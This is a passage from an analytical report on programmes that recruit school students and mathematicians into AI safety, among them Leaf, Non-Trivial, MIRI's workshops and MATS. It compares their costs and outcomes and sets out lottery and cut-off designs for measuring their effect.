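Leaf, which began in Britain in 2021, has come closest to following Low's advice. Jamie Harris, who ran it for several years, had once taught SHIC's course as a lunchtime club at a college of 2,400 students. About 15 came at first, and about 8 stayed until the end.

Leaf started with residential programmes. In 2023 it received 755 applications for one of them, and three months afterwards it compared the students it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. It found some positive changes, but fewer than Harris had hoped for given the cost, and he stopped running residential programmes. He also reported signs that some teenagers had found the ideas overwhelming.

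The online courses were much cheaper. A round in early 2024 cost about £30,000, or £250 for each student who finished at the most intensive level. In that round, the course The Mathematics of Morality attracted five times as many applications as the one on AI. Organisers who want to interest mathematicians in AI risk may therefore do better to start with mathematics.

Leaf now runs four five-week courses on ethics, AI, biology and policy for 15- to 19-year-olds. Students work through the material on their own, join a weekly discussion, and complete problem sheets and a project. In a flyer on an English school's website, Leaf (2026) advertises seminars with student mentors from Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League. Applicants solve puzzles and answer questions about how they would do good. On average, accepted students score at the 91st percentile of adults on the puzzles. About one adult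 in eleven would do as well, which is a far larger group than olympiad medallists.

*Help us find and support the world's most talented* (Leaf and Non-Trivial, 2026) reports that Leaf taught 367 students in summer 2025, about twice as many as the summer before, at half the net cost to its funders.

| | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,901 | 3,580 |
| Accepted | 11.2% | 13.5% |
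| Earned a certificate | 320 | 364 |
| Fees from parents | $45,000 | $59,000 |
| Surplus over the costs of the round | about $10,000 | about $19,000 |

Subtracting the surplus from the fees gives a cost of about $110 per certificate in both rounds. This leaves out general running costs, such as insurance and writing the courses. Families pay on a sliding scale, and about 40% pay nothing.

Leaf reports that 87% of the winter students earned a certificate, up from 68% in the previous round. Completion probably held steady in the summer. Leaf gives a summer figure of 76%, but it seems to have divided by everyone it accepted, including those who never enrolled, and by that measure the winter figure was about 73%.

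After the winter courses, students rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 out of 10 on average, and 82.5% said they had changed their views about the world's most pressing problems. Leaf reports that many described discovering careers in AI safety, biosecurity, policy or animal welfare, but it gives no separate figure for AI. These ratings should be treated with some caution because Leaf's 2023 follow-up was disappointing.

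### Non-Trivial

McIntyre later worked at 80,000 Hours and then founded Non-Trivial, an online programme in which 14- to 20-year-olds spend eight weeks on a research project. The programme initially offered each student $500, and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects, according to McIntyre's announcement, *Non-Trivial Fellowship*. By July 2022 it had received $1 million from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, according to *Non-Trivial* on the EA Forum.

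Non-Trivial received more than 35,000 applications in its first two years and had about 300 graduates, fewer than one for every hundred applications. Anyone of the right age could apply, but Non-Trivial also formed partnerships with contests, including the informatics olympiad and the American mathematics competitions. Of the 37 fellows in 2024 who reported their scores in the American competitions, 84% had qualified for the next round on the route to the IMO. Open applications therefore brought in many of the students whom a recruiter working from a list of olympiad contestants would have found.

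Non-Trivial took the risk of unduly influencing students more seriously than most programmes. It reviewed whether students were forming their own views, particularly about effective altruism. It then rewrote its worksheets, changed its prize rules so that they didn't favour any cause, and added criticism of effective altruism to the course. It hasn't published any test of whether these changes worked, but other programmes could easily copy them.

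At the end of 2024 Non-Trivial unexpectedly needed money because Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was ending its funding for high-school programmes. This probably also explains the exit grant that SPARC received that year. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker wrote that Non-Trivial met the funder's standard for cost-effectiveness, so the withdrawal does not show that Open Philanthropy thought such programmes had failed. Carina Initiatives, which also funds ESPR, has since become the main funder of both Leaf and Non-Trivial, and the two now share a charity.

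In 2026, 417 students completed Non-Trivial's introductory research programme and 125 completed the fellowship. The two programmes together cost about $300,000, or roughly $550 per completion. The cost is much higher for fellows, who get much more attention and some of whom win scholarships. Non-Trivial's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* invites outsiders to judge the fellows' projects, and lists METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the sponsors of the awards.

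### Clicks, referrals and jobs

Leaf and Non-Trivial publish more about what happens afterwards than SPARC or ESPR do, but most of their figures measure early steps.

| What they count | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscriptions for other organisations | over 15,000 in 2026 | A choice on an application form |
| Clicks on opportunities in their own newsletters | over 2,000 a month | Curiosity |
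| Referrals of former students to organisations | over 1,500 in 2026 | The organisers' effort |
| Change in career plans (Leaf, winter) | 5.1 out of 10 | Stated intention |
| Former students with a role in effective altruism or AI safety | over 40 | Jobs, training and volunteering |

In winter 2026, Leaf's 3,901 applicants took out about 7,000 subscriptions to six newsletters. Most subscriptions come from people who never took a selective course.

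The last row is the most informative, but besides AI safety jobs it includes people who help run university groups or have a role at a biosecurity organisation, research trainees at MATS, and people connected with Redwood Research. Leaf and Non-Trivial found these 40 people while tracing more than 500 former students, a share of about 8%. But Leaf alone had more than 3,000 former students on its mailing list by 2025. If the organisers traced the most successful people first, the true share could be closer to 1%.

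They also report dozens of publications, and one former student who helped write an AI law that an American state has passed. These are real achievements, though students this able might have managed them anyway. Many of the other former students are still at university, so the count of jobs should grow.

### Where olympiad training is scarce

Applications open to everyone still favour students who have had good teaching. The African Olympiad Academy, a boarding school in Kigali, Rwanda, tries to provide that teaching. It opened in 2025 with 15 boys and 15 girls from eight countries, all on full scholarships. The New Times' *Africa's first Olympiad-focused STEM school launched with bold mission* describes how the school finds students at under-represented and poorer schools through online training and camps. The academy has also recruited at the Kenya Math Olympiad, which reaches over 17,000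 students from more than 250 schools, according to CEMASTEA, one of the contest's organisers.

The executive director, Arun Shanmuganathan, used to train Rwanda's olympiad team. He decided that short camps were not enough and that students needed three years together. Low drew a similar but weaker conclusion from her workshops.

Within a year, 15 of the 30 students had made their national teams for the 2026 IMO, according to a press release from the African Olympiad Academy (2026). Students from the school and its other programmes won five honourable mentions, an award for solving a problem perfectly without winning a medal. Rwanda, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all had their best scores ever. The school deserves some of the credit, but it had chosen some of the strongest young mathematicians in these countries, and several would probably have made their teams anyway. The press release also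 claims the school reached more than 100,000 students in its first year, without explaining what "reached" means.

The school's founders want Africa to have its own AI experts, who can solve the continent's problems from an African perspective. They presented the school at Stanford University in February 2026. The announcement, Stanford HAI's *Nurturing Africa's AI Leaders through Math Olympiad* (2026), describes olympiad training as a powerful source of AI talent and names three former contestants: Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer; Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI; and Aravind Srinivas, a co-founder of Perplexity. All three are known for building AI businesses rather than for making AI safe. If the school succeeds, more African students will be able to choose safety research, but the school is not trying to recruit them into it.

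Rwanda is also trying to involve more students below this level. KT Press' *Olympiad program targets rural STEM talent in new development strategy* (2025) describes plans to bring more rural schools into the country's olympiad programme. Shanmuganathan praised the programme for involving so many students when other countries struggle to find any.

### Wide and narrow recruitment

| Programme | Students | Contact | Cost per student |
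|---|---|---|---|
| SHIC workshops, 2018 | 2,580 | 80 minutes to about 4 hours | not published |
| Leaf, 2026 | 684 | at least 25 hours | about $110, without general costs |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | 542 completions | up to 8 weeks | about $550 |
| SPARC, 2026 | about 30 | 11 days | up to about $5,000 |
| African Olympiad Academy, first class | 30 | 3 years | not published |

A low cost per student can be misleading. SHIC had about two and a half staff in 2018. If each staff member cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the workshops would have cost about $48 per student, but $25,000 for each of the five students who came back.

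Leaf is also much cheaper per hour than a camp. Its courses cost about $4 per student-hour, compared with nearly $40 at SPARC if students there spend about 12 hours a day with instructors and each other. An hour at a camp is worth more, though, because students can argue with AI researchers in person instead of reading alone at home.

The data do not show which approach produces more safety researchers for the money. SPARC has not published how many of its former students work in AI safety, Leaf and Non-Trivial do not report AI safety separately from other causes, and the programmes' students already differed before they applied.

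Programmes that recruit widely can also help more selective ones choose their students. In 2026 Leaf referred 43 of its winter graduates to Non-Trivial's introductory programme. Twenty had not applied on their own, and Non-Trivial had turned down the other 23 but admitted them after they did well at Leaf. Completing five weeks of voluntary homework, at a cost of about $110, gives at least a little evidence of the commitment that the critics of 2012 said a medal does not show.

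## Recruiting university students and trained mathematicians

Recruiters who approach people at university or later can give them research to do straight away. Both sides then find out whether the person is good at it and wants to continue. MIRI tried this in November 2012, when it invited three outsiders, including Paul Christiano, to spend a week in Berkeley with Yudkowsky.

### MIRI's mathematics workshops

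The four found a partial way round a limit that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, which is that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot define which of its own statements are true. Such a system can still assign probabilities to statements about itself that are right to within any margin of error, however small. The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but not how to compute it.

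This success led MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The April workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, among them Christiano, Critch and Steinhardt, three of the five founders of SPARC. The others lasted a week each.

Much of the work involved a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955:

*If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

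This is a problem for a machine built to design an improved version of itself, because it needs to establish that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same formal system, the machine has to prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. By Löb's theorem, the machine could then prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. A consistent machine can therefore fully trust only a successor whose reasoning is weaker than its own.

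The same theorem can help machines cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The formal system can prove that this implication holds, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. Participants in the April workshop developed this idea into a paper.

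Thirty-five people attended the 2013 workshops. Almost all were under 30, three were women, and three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. MIRI did not report how many had done well in contests, although Muehlhauser had wanted people capable of winning IMO medals. From June to December, 227 people sent serious applications to attend. By the end of the year, MIRI had judged 60 of these applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop.

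MIRI soon hired two participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares, then at Google, had taught himself from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks in time for the December workshop. The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* show that four more later joined the staff, including Critch, a former Jane Street trader. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced his arrival and plans to hire a seventh participant, Mihály Bárász. Counting Bárász, MIRI recruited seven of the 34 participants other than Yudkowsky, or about one in five.

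None of the school programmes has reported a rate close to this. But people who give up a week to work on mathematical logic are unusually interested to begin with, and some already knew MIRI well. The rate also excludes people who did safety work elsewhere, such as Jan Leike, who was a student in 2013 and later led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

From 2015 MIRI also ran a summer fellowship with CFAR. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the first one led to one full-time and two part-time research hires. The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on CFAR's reasoning techniques and two on MIRI's research agenda before working on problems together. By 2019, when MIRI advertised the fifth programme, it was inviting programmers as well as mathematicians and computer scientists.

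### Why pure mathematics faded

In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that mathematicians had done less work on MIRI's problems after going home than he had hoped. Many of the problems could be stated without mentioning AI, which made them easier to present to academics. But he found that people who treated them purely as mathematics could work all day on something close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing useful for it. The most progress came from people who had AI in mind throughout. Leading researchers also complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough.

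In August 2016 MIRI held its first workshop on machine learning and AI safety, which covered problems that researchers could study in existing systems. It held three more by April 2017. MIRI's list of workshops does not explain the change. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a commenter recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI described making AI safe as more of a mathematics problem than a programming one, and that it later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. If so, MIRI may have run out of time without deciding that mathematics was the wrong approach.

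Another commenter thinks many of the problems were either too hard or too vague. Some were too hard because programs are so varied that it is very difficult to prove general facts about them. Others were too vague. For example, a machine that weighs its options may need to work out what would happen if its own code produced a different answer. Since the code can produce only one answer, this requires working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Before anyone can prove a theorem about that, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, which is a problem for philosophers. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed.

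### MATS

The main way into the field for new researchers is now a mentored fellowship. The best-documented is MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which runs in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 programme offers fellows 12 weeks of full-time research, $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly. They usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. About 80% of those who apply to stay another 6 to 12 months are accepted.

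It is hard to get in. An unsigned analysis, MATS (2026), describes how the programme chose its fellows for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed, and about 600 people went through to the mentors, who made about 120 offers. For experimental research the score was

*0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

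Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, which was 35% of the total, so it counted for only 7% overall. It could matter much more once applicants reached the mentors. Mentors who study the inner workings of neural networks gave it a lot of weight, and Christiano's group, ARC, wants fellows with a strong mathematical background. A mathematician's chances therefore depend heavily on which mentors they apply to.

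One unsuccessful applicant, yeedrag (2025), recorded in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on forms and tests for MATS, compared with nine hours for the two IMO exam papers.

### Does a contest-like test help?

The analysis of MATS's selection compares applicants by education, research record, references and test scores, but not by olympiad results. The closest data to contest results are scores on CodeSignal, an online programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these scores with admission decisions and with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows.

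| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant had outscored a rejected one | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 78% | +0.02 |

A test that predicted nothing would give 50% in the middle column. This test therefore predicted who got in, but not who did well afterwards. The analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

That conclusion may go too far, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. Fellows admitted with low programming scores were probably strong in other ways, which could hide a real link between programming and research. Nivard makes a similar objection to studies of elite performers. The same selection effect may also explain why, in all three cohorts, fellows with higher programming scores got slightly lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission. The safer conclusion is that a test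 score adds little once selectors have seen an applicant's research and references.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that everything in the applications together explains 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures are rough because each cohort in the comparison had fewer than 70 fellows. MATS already links applications to later ratings, so it could start testing whether contest results predict good safety research just by adding a question about olympiads.

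For policy work, MATS looks for clear writing, familiarity with government and enough technical knowledge to work with AI systems. It particularly wants people from fields such as national security, cybersecurity and nuclear policy. Mathematics olympiads don't test any of these skills. There seem to be no published figures on how many former contestants enter policy fellowships.

### What the fellows did next

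In its call for winter 2027 applicants, MATS counts 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. One in ten has co-founded an AI safety start-up. Earlier in 2026, MATS put the share working in the field at 80%, but for people who had finished before 2025. The newer graduates have had less time to find a job, which may explain the drop. The MATS announcement for an earlier cohort lists employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

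These figures are more useful than those in the 2024 MATS alumni survey, which only 46% of alumni answered. Of the 72 respondents, 78% were doing alignment research. Depending on what the non-respondents were doing, the share of all alumni doing this research could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%.

MATS fellows have also produced more than 215 publications, which other researchers have cited over 17,000 times. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that of 148 people whose last cohort was the sixth or seventh, 113 (76%) had published something since. In the ninth cohort, 12 of 87 people had published, but they had only had about six months to do so.

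In a 2025 survey, alumni told MATS how the programme had helped them. Research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three help someone get hired, and together they received more than twice as many mentions as skill. MATS may therefore help partly by showing employers who is already good, which is still useful if employers would otherwise overlook these people. But only 123 people answered, and those with successful careers were probably more likely to reply.

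### The appeals of 2026

In 2026 mathematicians began asking their colleagues to help with AI safety. One, who writes as alkjash, published a list of answers to sceptical colleagues. Some complain that AI research is ugly linear algebra, and alkjash replies that parts of it, such as the cooperating programs from MIRI's workshops, are as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics. Language models can now do much of the tedious work, which leaves people to choose good questions, and alkjash thinks nobody has better taste in questions than mathematicians. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the piece because alkjash had written it with help from Claude and ChatGPT.

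alkjash suggests starting reading groups, contacting the university's AI safety society, trying a short fellowship and applying for grants. People with established careers have a further option in the new MATS Residency, which supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One of its tracks is for people moving from neighbouring fields, including academics who want to use a sabbatical to change direction.

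*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk to humanity. Its author thought it would be much easier to persuade many of them not to join than to turn them into safety researchers. In private conversations, the author had already persuaded about 20 acquaintances that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%. But these conversations worked partly because the author knew the people well, and would be hard to repeat with strangers. Recommending a book seldom worked without a long explanation first, which suggests that mailing books to strangers may not work well. Online articles did better, though the author thought even their usual choice was too long and left out important context.

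One commenter asked whether MIRI's old strategy of turning safety problems into attractive mathematical puzzles had ever won anyone over, but nobody gave a clear answer. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that puzzles can get mathematicians to a workshop, but somebody then has to interest them in AI. Another participant had just published over 100 pages of open problems for mathematicians, which Claude and GPT had generated. With so many problems available, knowing which are worth solving matters even more.

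### Do mathematicians have the right skills?

alkjash's main argument is that mathematics is the hardest part of many practical problems. A mathematician who learns to act outside the subject can therefore do very well, since that is easier to learn than algebraic geometry. As evidence, alkjash says that many leading AI researchers have a deep background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. But a list of successes gives no success rate.

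A commenter on the other post made a better case, arguing that mathematicians often notice something nobody has described before and invent a language for discussing it precisely. AI safety lacks good definitions for many of its central ideas, so this could help a great deal. But a researcher who had left the field a couple of years earlier doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, because few people are willing to leave a difficult question unresolved for years. Another commenter, who loves mathematics, thought it was good training for safety research but would not want it to take up most of a person's training.

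The case for recruiting mathematicians is strongest for theoretical groups such as ARC and weaker for experimental work, where MATS's selectors gave far more weight to programming and research experience.

### Is good judgement scarcer than technical skill?

The most important objection in the discussion came from a commenter who, judging by a later reply, was Wei Dai, a participant in MIRI's 2013 workshop on decision theory. He argued that humanity is much better at developing technology than at deciding what to do with it. In his view, the people with the best strategic judgement saw the danger from AI early and joined the field first, so the average quality of judgement falls as more people join, and a brilliant newcomer with poor judgement can easily do harm.

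One reader replied that the average hardly matters, because organisations can let a few people with good judgement direct many with technical skill. Dai answered that even the early arrivals were not good enough for this. His example was the distinction between safety problems that company leaders can easily understand and those they can't. Leaders may refuse to release a system until somebody solves the first kind, so solving those problems can bring the release forward while the second kind remain. He thought this obvious in retrospect, yet nobody had written it down until late 2025.

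Dai's objection applies especially to mathematicians because they are used to pursuing partial solutions, which works well in mathematics. As another commenter observed, a mathematician can usually make some progress on a problem and can hardly make it worse. But in AI, a clever partial solution can make a dangerous system easier to sell. alkjash unintentionally gives an example. Mathematicians worked with AI companies on tests such as FrontierMath, which alkjash thinks are probably part of the reason models are now so good at mathematics.

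The reply about organisations is convincing only if the people in charge have good judgement and want to reduce the risk. A mathematician who joins a careful safety group can rely on its leaders to choose the problems, but one who joins an AI company without having thought about the risk will probably rely on managers who also have a product to release. Recruiters should therefore care about where mathematicians go as well as how able they are. The author's modest aim of persuading colleagues not to join AI companies has the advantage that a mathematician can follow that advice without any talent for safety research.

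## Did the programmes change careers, and at what cost?

Neel Nanda, the British IMO gold medallist who later led research at Google DeepMind, came to AI safety partly through a novel and a camp. In a testimonial that Asya Bergal collected for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says he discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he read at 14. He attended the ESPR camp at 17 or 18, then made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he was being too perfectionist about safety careers and should find out more about them. In 2020 he nearly took a full-time job at Jane Street, but did three safety internships instead and then joined Anthropic.

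It is hard to say how much ESPR contributed to this career. Without the camp, Nanda would still have read the novel, and he might well have joined the same group at Cambridge. He can list his influences, but he can't know what he would have done if he had stayed at home that summer. Measuring a camp's effect requires comparing its students with similar students who didn't go, and hardly anyone has done this.

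### Seventeen programmes and no comparison groups

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 of the field's training and career programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, AI Safety Camp, Anthropic's fellowship and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. The specialist used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page. The specialist would have accepted any comparison with people who had not taken part, whether rejected applicants, a matched group or people who had lost a lottery for places, but not participants' own accounts of what they would have done otherwise.

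| What the programme had published | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison with people who did not take part | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate to the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

None of the 17 mainly serves school students, so the audit leaves out SPARC, ESPR, Atlas, Leaf and Non-Trivial. Leaf would have done better than all 17 on the first measure, because in 2023 it compared its participants with narrowly rejected applicants. The comparison came too soon to show anything about careers, but it still helped Leaf decide to drop its residential programmes.

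The auditor was struck that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might have entered the field anyway, in which case much of MATS's success would be a selection effect.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers faster, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He cited a survey of alumni in which 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had never published the results.

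Helping people enter the field sooner is a real benefit, but showing that a programme does this also requires a comparison. As the auditor pointed out, MATS could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field. Coefficient Giving's private investigations may be excellent, but other donors and organisers can't learn from them, and Coefficient Giving is assessing its own funding decisions.

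Kidd also objected that powerful AI may be only a few years away, so no cohort can be spared for an experiment, and that MATS's mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows. These are good reasons not to assign places at random, but they don't count against looking up what happened to the people MATS turned down, which would change nothing for the mentors or fellows.

One commenter thought the question was a distraction because, they believed, the programmes work and at least do no harm. Neither claim is safe to assume, since a programme could lead a gifted mathematician to a job making AI more capable. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded more constructively to the audit by publishing its own assessment, including its response rate and full costs. It hopes to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

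### A randomised study of summer programmes

The closest thing to a proper test of a camp is a study from outside AI safety. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, studied three summer programmes in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) at an unnamed leading technical university in the north-eastern United States. They published a revised version in a journal as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (2026).

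All three programmes took students in the summer before their last year of school, and students paid only for travel. One brought students to the campus for six weeks of classes based on the university's first-year curriculum. Another lasted a week and centred on an engineering project. The third ran online for six months, with five days on campus. Each included some advice on applying to university.

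The study covered 2,084 students who applied from 2014 to 2016, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. About 35% were Black and 43% Hispanic, and a quarter had no parent who had attended a four-year college. Their average mathematics score was two standard deviations above the national average, which puts a typical student in roughly the top 2 or 3% of the country.

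The university wanted its strongest applicants to get a place, so Cohodes and colleagues could not simply draw names from a hat. In 2015 and 2016 they ranked the applicants and split them into two blocks. Everyone in the higher block got an offer, and a lottery decided which of the three programmes it was for. In the lower block, a lottery decided who got an offer from the online programme and who got nothing. (The 2014 lottery had three blocks.)

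No student in the higher block went without an offer, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of the six-week programme in two steps. Students with an offer from it were 11 percentage points more likely to enrol at the host university than students in the same block with an online offer. In the lower block, an online offer raised enrolment there by 4 points compared with no offer. Adding the two gives

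*11 + 4 = 15 percentage points.*

This assumes that the online programme helps stronger and weaker applicants equally. Cohodes and colleagues checked this and found some differences, but no consistent pattern.

The table shows their main estimates. They count everybody who received an offer, including the 13% to 23% who did not take it up.

| | No offer | Six weeks | One week | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
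| Enrolled at the host university | 6% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Enrolled at any elite college | 48% | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | 77% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
| STEM degree within six years | 52% | 64% | 64% | 55% |
| Cost per student in 2015 | – | $15,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The gains in elite enrolment are fairly certain, but the gains in STEM degrees are less certain. A chart in the paper shows STEM degree gains of 10 to 11 percentage points for the six-week and one-week programmes, with standard errors of about 6, so the true effects could be anywhere from zero to about 20. J-PAL's summary gives a larger gain of 20 points for the six-week programme, but it was written when the five-year graduation figures covered only two of the three cohorts.

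The programmes changed where students applied to college rather than making them more interested in science. Just after the summer, 93% of students planned to major in a STEM subject, whether or not they had received an offer. But 78% of those in the six-week programme applied to the host university, compared with 32% of the students without an offer. Many then went to colleges with higher graduation rates. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *From STEM to earn* (2026), Cohodes says "When we intervene matters", because a programme that starts at a strong college cannot reach students who never apply to one.

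Olympiad winners have less to gain in this way. Most already know which universities are best, and those from poorer countries often need scholarships more than advice. An AI safety camp also has a harder job, because it has to interest students in a subject few had planned to work on. SPARC's funders therefore can't use the study to estimate how many safety researchers to expect.

It does show that a prestigious programme for 17-year-olds can hold a lottery without turning away its best applicants. It also shows why organisers should use public records where they can. In the first long survey, 85% to 90% of students with an offer replied, but only 65% of those without one. The figures on degrees don't depend on who replied, because they come from university records.

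### Three ways to test a camp

Suppose a camp has 40 places. The organisers could admit the best 20 applicants and draw the other 20 by lot from the next 40 on their list. Several years later, they would compare the careers of the 20 who won the draw with those of the 20 who lost. Winners who didn't attend would still be counted as winners, because the keenest students are the most likely to attend and leaving out the others would bias the comparison. Since only chance separates the two groups, any difference too large to be explained by luck would be the camp's counterfactual effect.

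Some of the audit's readers thought it harsh to let luck decide something so important to a young person's career. Others replied that luck already decides it, because nobody can rank similar applicants accurately. There is some evidence for this. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again, the scores typically changed by more than one point out of ten. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A lottery seems at least as fair as ranking similar applicants, if organisers announce it in advance and tell the losers that they were good enough.

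Organisers who dislike lotteries can instead use their admission scores to compare the later careers of applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Agarwal and Gaule did with medal boundaries. The auditor recommends this design for the 17 programmes, with full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision as the main outcome. Most of the information needed is on LinkedIn. A camp for school students would have to wait much longer or measure an earlier step towards such work.

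The method fails if organisers often overrule their own scores. A reader with experience of hiring also warned that panel members may use the same score to mean different things. Applicants supplied their details for an admission decision, so organisers need permission or another legal basis to study them afterwards, and should be especially careful with minors. Organisers should also publish their measures of success before they look at the results. Otherwise, an organisation could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were flattering.

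The simplest design is to follow up the rejected applicants who came closest to getting in and compare them with the accepted students. This needs neither a lottery nor a strict cut-off, but the accepted students were probably more promising to begin with, so selection explains part of the gap between the groups. If more promising students are also more likely to enter the field anyway, the gap is an upper limit on the camp's effect. A small gap would then suggest that the camp had little effect, but a large one could come from the camp, selection or both.

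Atlas had thousands of applicants, so there were plenty of rejected applicants to follow up, but not every programme has as many. A reader of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* recalled that the camp had admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018. Rejected students may also attend other programmes. Sparcalum, a critic whom Atlas turned down, had already been to SPARC. Comparing a camp's students with students like these shows how much better the camp is than the alternatives, which may be what a funder most needs to know.

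Lotteries and cut-offs usually measure the effect on borderline applicants, but organisers often care most about the best ones. Someone who has worked with ML4Good thought that the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The auditor answered that the most impressive people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both claims are plausible, and nobody has tested either. Organisers could test them by copying the higher block in the university study and drawing lots to decide which top applicants get the camp and which get a much cheaper online course.

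### How many students a test needs

Few people enter AI safety, so a test needs a lot of students. Suppose that 5% of students would enter the field without a camp and 15% would do so after attending it. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the camp has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. With 15% and 5%, this becomes

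*7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 137,*

or about 140 people in each group. A camp that filled all 40 places by lottery would need four summers to get there. If it filled only 20 places that way, it would need seven. The organisers would then have to wait for the last students to start their careers.

That example assumes that the camp triples the share of students who enter the field. If it raises the share from 5% to 10%, each group needs about 430 people, or 11 summers of 40 students. If it raises the share from 5% to 6%, each group needs more than 8,000. A camp could be well worth its cost and still be too small for anybody to prove it. One of the audit's readers pointed out that failing to find a clear effect does not show that there is none.

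Camps can reduce the problem by pooling their data. If SPARC, ESPR and similar programmes asked the same questions and ran the same lottery, they could collect as much data in two summers as one camp would in many years. They could also measure steps that more students take, such as applying for a safety course within two years. If 40% of the students admitted by lottery did that and 20% of those turned away, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Many students who apply for a course won't go on to a career in the field, but a camp that doesn't increase applications probably isn't producing many researchers.

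### The price of one more researcher

A funder who knew the size of the effect could work out what each additional researcher costs:

*cost per additional researcher = total cost ÷ (students × rise in probability)*

Suppose a camp spends $500,000 on 40 students (the figures are invented). If it raises each student's chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points, it produces two additional researchers on average, at a cost of $250,000 each. If it raises that chance by only 1 point, it produces an average of 0.4 additional researchers, and the cost per additional researcher is $1.25 million. Students could praise the camp equally in either case in a survey on the last day.

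Dividing the cost per student by the rise gives the same answer and makes programmes easier to compare. At a rise of 5 points, SPARC, at $5,000 per student, would cost $100,000 per additional researcher, while Atlas, at about $77,000 per student in 2022, would cost about $1.5 million. Leaf, at $110 per student, would cost $110,000 per additional researcher even if it changed the career of only one student in a thousand. A cheap course with a tiny effect could therefore do more per dollar than an excellent camp.

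The university study also found no clear sign that a longer, more expensive programme produced more science graduates. Its estimated gain in STEM degrees was 12 points for both the six-week and the one-week programme, which works out at about $125,000 per additional degree for six weeks and $17,000 for one. These costs are very rough because the estimated gains are so uncertain.

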